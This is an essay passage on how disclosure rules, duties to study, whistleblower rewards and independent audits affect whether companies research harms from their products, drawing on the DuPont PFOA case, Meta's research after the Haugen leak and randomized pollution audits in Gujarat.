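*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) explains how requiring companies to disclose what they learn about their products can discourage them from doing research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sees a 70% chance that a $4 million study will clear its product. Good news would raise profits by $10 million, and bad news would cut them by $15 million if customers heard it. If the company can keep bad news to itself, its expected gain before the cost of the study is $7 million (70% of $10 million), so it pays for the study. If the law makes it publish whatever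 it finds, the expected gain falls to $2.5 million, which is less than the study costs, so it doesn't run the study. Customers may be suspicious of a company that publishes nothing, but they can't tell whether it is hiding something or never looked.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for the public. However, the public gains from secrecy in their model only because companies publish more good news. Companies still hide the bad news, which is the news that matters most in a dispute about harm to children. The best argument for leaving internal research alone is that a company that learns of a danger in private might fix it, but DuPont did not fix the danger it learned about.

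Events after Haugen's 2021 leak give the objection some support. Facebook closed some internal discussion groups to most of its staff, and in 2022 Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, saying the work would continue elsewhere. Twitter's new owner dismissed most of a team that had published research on bias in Twitter's ranking. But research continued, though it became more guarded. Meta ran MYST and a twelve-country survey in 2023, and says it approved nearly 180 studies related to virtual reality. These examples are scattered, and cost-cutting or fear of leaks could explain the restrictions and cuts just as well as fear of lawsuits.

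### Duties to study, protected disclosure and outside audit

The objection is much weaker if the law makes companies do the research. Polinsky and Shavell accept that compulsory disclosure would be better if a government could perfectly regulate what companies study, though they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. Wagner argues in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022) that liability rules should require companies to investigate what they have deliberately avoided learning. The proposal builds on Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", in which a court orders a company to produce information as well as pay money.

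In the DuPont case, lawyers for the people living near the factory used settlement money to offer each of them $400 for a blood test and an interview. About 65,000 took part, and an independent panel linked PFOA to six diseases. DuPont then settled the resulting claims for $670 million. An order for similar research at a platform could cost much less, because the company already has the software to test a feature on randomly chosen users.

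Company directors may also have a duty to ask about harm. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, have become more willing to let shareholders sue directors who failed to monitor serious risks, and a lack of records can now count against the directors. After two Boeing 737 Max planes crashed, shareholders obtained 44,000 internal documents. But in 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to see company records.

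Rewarding or protecting people who disclose evidence of harm also makes a company more likely to get caught. An American who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep at least 15% of the money recovered. Shapira and Zingales want similar rewards for exposing pollution. An employee of 3M, which made PFOA, alerted the regulator, and that warning eventually led lawyers to DuPont. A DuPont employee who kept quiet explained, "I wasn't about to go against the paycheck that supported my family." Shapira and Zingales guess that a reward of tens of millions of dollars would have changed someone's mind. Companies also disclose more when they are offered protection, as the 11,000 reports from the 1991 amnesty show, although a company that expects another amnesty may wait for it.

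Outside audits have the best experimental support. In Gujarat, India, factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported that factories met the limits when they did not. Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to assign auditors at random to some factories, pay them from a central fund and recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. Gilmore and colleagues suggest taxing harmful industries to fund research that the companies neither choose nor manage. An auditor of a recommender system would face the same temptation to please whoever pays, although a teenager's well-being is harder to measure than chimney smoke.
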